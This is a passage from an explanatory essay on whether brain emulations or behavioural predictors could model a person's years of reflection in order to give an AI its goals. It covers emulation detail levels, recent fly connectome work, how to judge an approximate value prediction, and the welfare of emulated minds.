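A predictor might learn about those workings from behaviour. Suppose Fred likes Sudoku. Checking a finished puzzle is much easier than solving one, so even someone who can't solve them would notice if a simulated Fred kept filling in the wrong numbers. To pass as Fred, the predictor has to solve the puzzles he solves. The same is true of his other abilities, so a very good predictor would need most of them.

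But a predictor can have the same abilities as Fred without using the same mechanism. It might try every digit in every square, while Fred looks for familiar patterns. The difference would show up in which puzzles he finds hard, how long he takes, and what mistakes he makes when he is tired. The more of this the record includes, the more a predictor gains by imitating the way Fred thinks. But it gains nothing from imitating a process that doesn't affect the recorded behaviour, such as doubts building up over weeks.

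Researchers could also look inside the network. Suppose they find that a quantity rises whenever the simulated Fred thinks about promises, and that raising it artificially makes him behave as real people do after weeks of doubt. They could then run this part of the model forward and alter it from inside. The network would be emulation-grade in that respect, even though it simulated no neurons.

In principle, then, there is no sharp boundary between a behavioural predictor and an emulation-grade model. But it is easy to mistake information about a mechanism for the mechanism itself. A map of traffic noise, for example, shows where the main roads are but not where drivers will go if a bridge closes. The mouse network's information about connections between neurons may be similarly limited. To find out, researchers would have to alter the network and a real brain in the same way and compare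 the results.

### How much detail does a human being need?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists 11 levels at which a computer could model a brain. For most of them, it estimates how many calculations per second a computer would need to simulate a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model represents | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in traditional AI programs | – |
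| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons, and the state of their connections | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ |
| 8–9 | States and positions of groups of proteins | 10²⁷–10³⁰ |
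| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. One participant, John Fiala, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes one brain different from another.

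The answer depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that small details have no important effect on the larger pattern. Engineers can predict what a calculator will display without modelling its electrons, because small variations in current don't change the digits. In turbulent water, however, small swirls can alter large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom note that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision, so details that small can matter. If the brain had no scale separation at any practical level, emulating it would be impossible.

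The same idea supports much simpler models. If Fred's slow thinking depends only on things like beliefs, motives and doubts, a model could represent those directly and leave out his neurons. A model of his change of mind about promises needs only two numbers, the rate at which his doubt fades and the limit at which he gives up his principle. A simulation of every molecule in his brain would give the same result but take far more computation.

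However, simple models require more understanding. A developer modelling Fred's doubts has to know that doubts accumulate and have a limit. To build an emulation, the developer needs a detailed scan and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours, but doesn't need to know what a doubt is. The roadmap presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, fine detail could make up for psychologists' lack of a theory of reflection.

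Emulation may also reduce the distribution shift. After five years of reflection, Fred is in a situation no one has ever been in, but most of his neurons are probably still receiving the same sorts of signals as when he orders breakfast. If researchers have measured how neurons respond to those signals, they can use the same rules throughout. This is the best reason to expect an emulation to succeed where a behavioural predictor fails. The argument is weaker if Fred takes a drug nobody has taken or has a memory twice the normal size, because his neurons might also be in new conditions.

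So how detailed the model must be depends on what Fred does. A model of his beliefs may be enough to predict how he responds when someone points out a contradiction in them. If he takes a new drug, predicting its effects may require modelling chemical concentrations. A simpler model can be used if the reflection procedure excludes such changes, so the argument doesn't show that predicting every long reflection requires an emulation.

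### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain at any of the levels the experts thought necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. An emulation needs a map of the neurons and their connections, recordings of how the neurons behave, and a computer model that combines the two. The maps are improving fastest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 for larval zebrafish.

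In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. As of the 2025 report, the largest human sample mapped in similar detail was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contained around 16,000 cells, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its neurons.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the report, estimates much lower costs for brain mapping. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons could take 17 years and cost billions of dollars. The essay's estimate is now about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and software that traces neurons automatically. At the same price per neuron, a map of 100 billion human neurons would cost about $140 billion. The images would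 fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain, because it leaves out much of how the neurons behave. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. One influential simulation of a fly brain gave every neuron the same properties and set the overall strength of the connections by trial and error. The simulation still reproduced some simple behaviour, probably because a fly's wiring determines much of what it does. Learning matters more in the cortex of mammals, including people.

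Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a version with a body. The company connected a model of about 140,000 neurons to a virtual fly with 87 joints, which walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats. Only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a real fly's brain are used to steer the body, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The system is an impressive combination of existing parts, but a model of Fred with the same omissions couldn't change his mind.

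The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, and the Asimov Press essay gives a similar estimate. Rapid progress in AI could shorten that time. But if developers need to give an AI goals before then, they can't take them from an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, mentions long reflection as a possible long-term use for emulations, and separately discusses whether emulations could arrive early enough to reduce the risks of the first very capable AI systems.

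### What would count as a good enough prediction?

Any model a developer chooses will only approximate Fred. In an online discussion of Christiano's proposal, one researcher objected that it is hard to say what counts as a valid approximate prediction of long deliberation. The error in a weather forecast can be measured in degrees, but there is no obvious unit for the distance between two sets of values.

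Counting an approximation's errors doesn't show whether an AI can safely use it to choose between futures. Suppose an AI chooses between a million possible futures, and its approximation of Fred's value function is right about all but one, a worthless future that it ranks above all the others. The approximation is 99.9999% accurate, but the AI still chooses the worthless future. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes this danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone tries to maximize it.

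A better definition would weight each error by how much it matters. But to do that, the developer needs to know what is valuable, which the simulation was supposed to determine. The researcher objected that one can't define a good approximation without first specifying the AI's goal in some other way.

Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to settle on a prediction. Its goal is whatever the reflection would conclude, and it should choose the best action given its uncertainty about that. Suppose a bold action scores 10 if Fred would conclude that it is right and −100 if he wouldn't, while a cautious action scores 6 either way. If the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that Fred would approve, the bold action has an expected score of −23, so the AI chooses the cautious one. It chooses the bold action only if it is more than about 96.4% sure that Fred would approve.

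Christiano's reply answers the objection about meaning by treating an approximate prediction as a set of probabilities for Fred's possible conclusions. It also makes large errors count for more. But an AI that is 99% sure when it should be 70% sure will take the bold action, and nobody has results from long reflection to test its confidence against, so the developer can't tell whether the approximation is good enough.

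Sandberg and Bostrom suggest another standard, that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The simulation's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. This standard avoids having to decide which conclusions count as similar, but it is very demanding, and a developer would still have to show that the errors stay that small for ten years.

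The roadmap's criterion for an emulation of an individual is easier to meet. The emulation has to keep most of the person's memories and skills and be more like the original brain than like any other. A model could be more like Fred than like anyone else alive and still wrongly predict whether he would give up his principle.

### The same test applied to an emulation

An emulation would also have to predict years of reflection after passing much shorter tests. Researchers would compare its activity with recordings from the brain and its behaviour with the person's. Whole-brain recordings in small animals last from minutes to hours, and recordings from individual human neurons cover only tiny areas. Two emulations of Fred might differ only in how quickly a strengthened connection between neurons weakens. If the difference takes weeks to affect their behaviour, both will pass an hour-long test.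 A model built from rules for opinions has the same problem telling fading doubts from lasting ones.

Researchers could directly study how connections weaken, for example in animals, without waiting for someone to reflect for ten years. A behavioural predictor offers no such shortcut. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of neural activity often fit many different settings of a model, so researchers also need experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. They can do far fewer of these experiments in people than in worms or fish.

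Current brain-mapping methods also destroy the brain, because researchers preserve it after death and cut it into very thin slices. Fred would be dead, so they couldn't compare the emulation with his later behaviour or ask him whether it had gone wrong. They would have to check the emulation against recordings from before he died.

Some demonstrations with virtual flies show that a model with realistic wiring can fail to generalize. One fly appears to play the video game Beat Saber, but Mineault reports that its creator trained it too closely on one piece of music and it can't play others. Other projects add a flexible program that learns to produce the right behaviour whatever the wiring does. In such cases, a detailed brain map contributes little to the result, and success on one task is no evidence that the fly would behave realistically on another.

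An emulation also needs a body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that researchers have to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body, but someone has to decide which parts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its author becomes less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but people who have never been hungry may care less about those who are. The post argues that choosing what to simulate, and for how long, builds ethical judgments into what looks like a purely technical design.

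The result also depends on whom the emulated Fred talks to. If he is alone for ten years, the simulation may mostly show the effects of isolation. If his colleagues are emulations too, researchers have to scan more people. If they are behavioural predictors, their errors affect him through conversation. After years with colleagues who all resemble the average person, even a perfect copy of Fred might end up agreeing with them.

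Finally, one run of an emulation gives only one of the paths Fred might have taken, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this, as long as each run stays within the range of what the original might have done. A developer would therefore need many runs to estimate how likely each conclusion is. If 70 out of 100 runs reached the same conclusion, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

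### If the detail is necessary, someone may be in there

If an emulation of Fred can feel anything, a hundred runs of ten years would be a thousand years of someone's experience, possibly including loneliness, grief and fear of what happens when the program stops. Developers would also have to test early versions that don't work properly, and a faulty emulation might suffer in ways that no one recognizes. Yudkowsky's worry about harming simulated people is therefore strongest for emulations, the kind of model we should use if the argument for emulation is right.

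People already disagree about whether virtual flies are conscious. Mineault reports that some people felt uneasy about the recent experiments, and that one suggested the virtual fly was being tortured. He is confident that these virtual brains aren't conscious, but Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as saying that the company's fly is conscious in a limited way. Outside scientists thought the company had published too little evidence to support its claims. An emulated Fred would be much harder to dismiss, since he could say that he was suffering.

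Developers could ask the real Fred for permission before scanning him, and let each copy stop whenever he wanted. But a copy in his third year might no longer agree to what the original Fred accepted. Letting copies leave could also distort the result. If 30 out of 100 stopped early, the developers would have conclusions only from the 70 who stayed, and those who left might have come to different views about what makes a life worth living.

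A less detailed model may not avoid the problem. If a behavioural predictor became accurate by learning the processes that make Fred think and feel, running it for ten years might also harm someone, and its developers might not realize there was anyone to ask.
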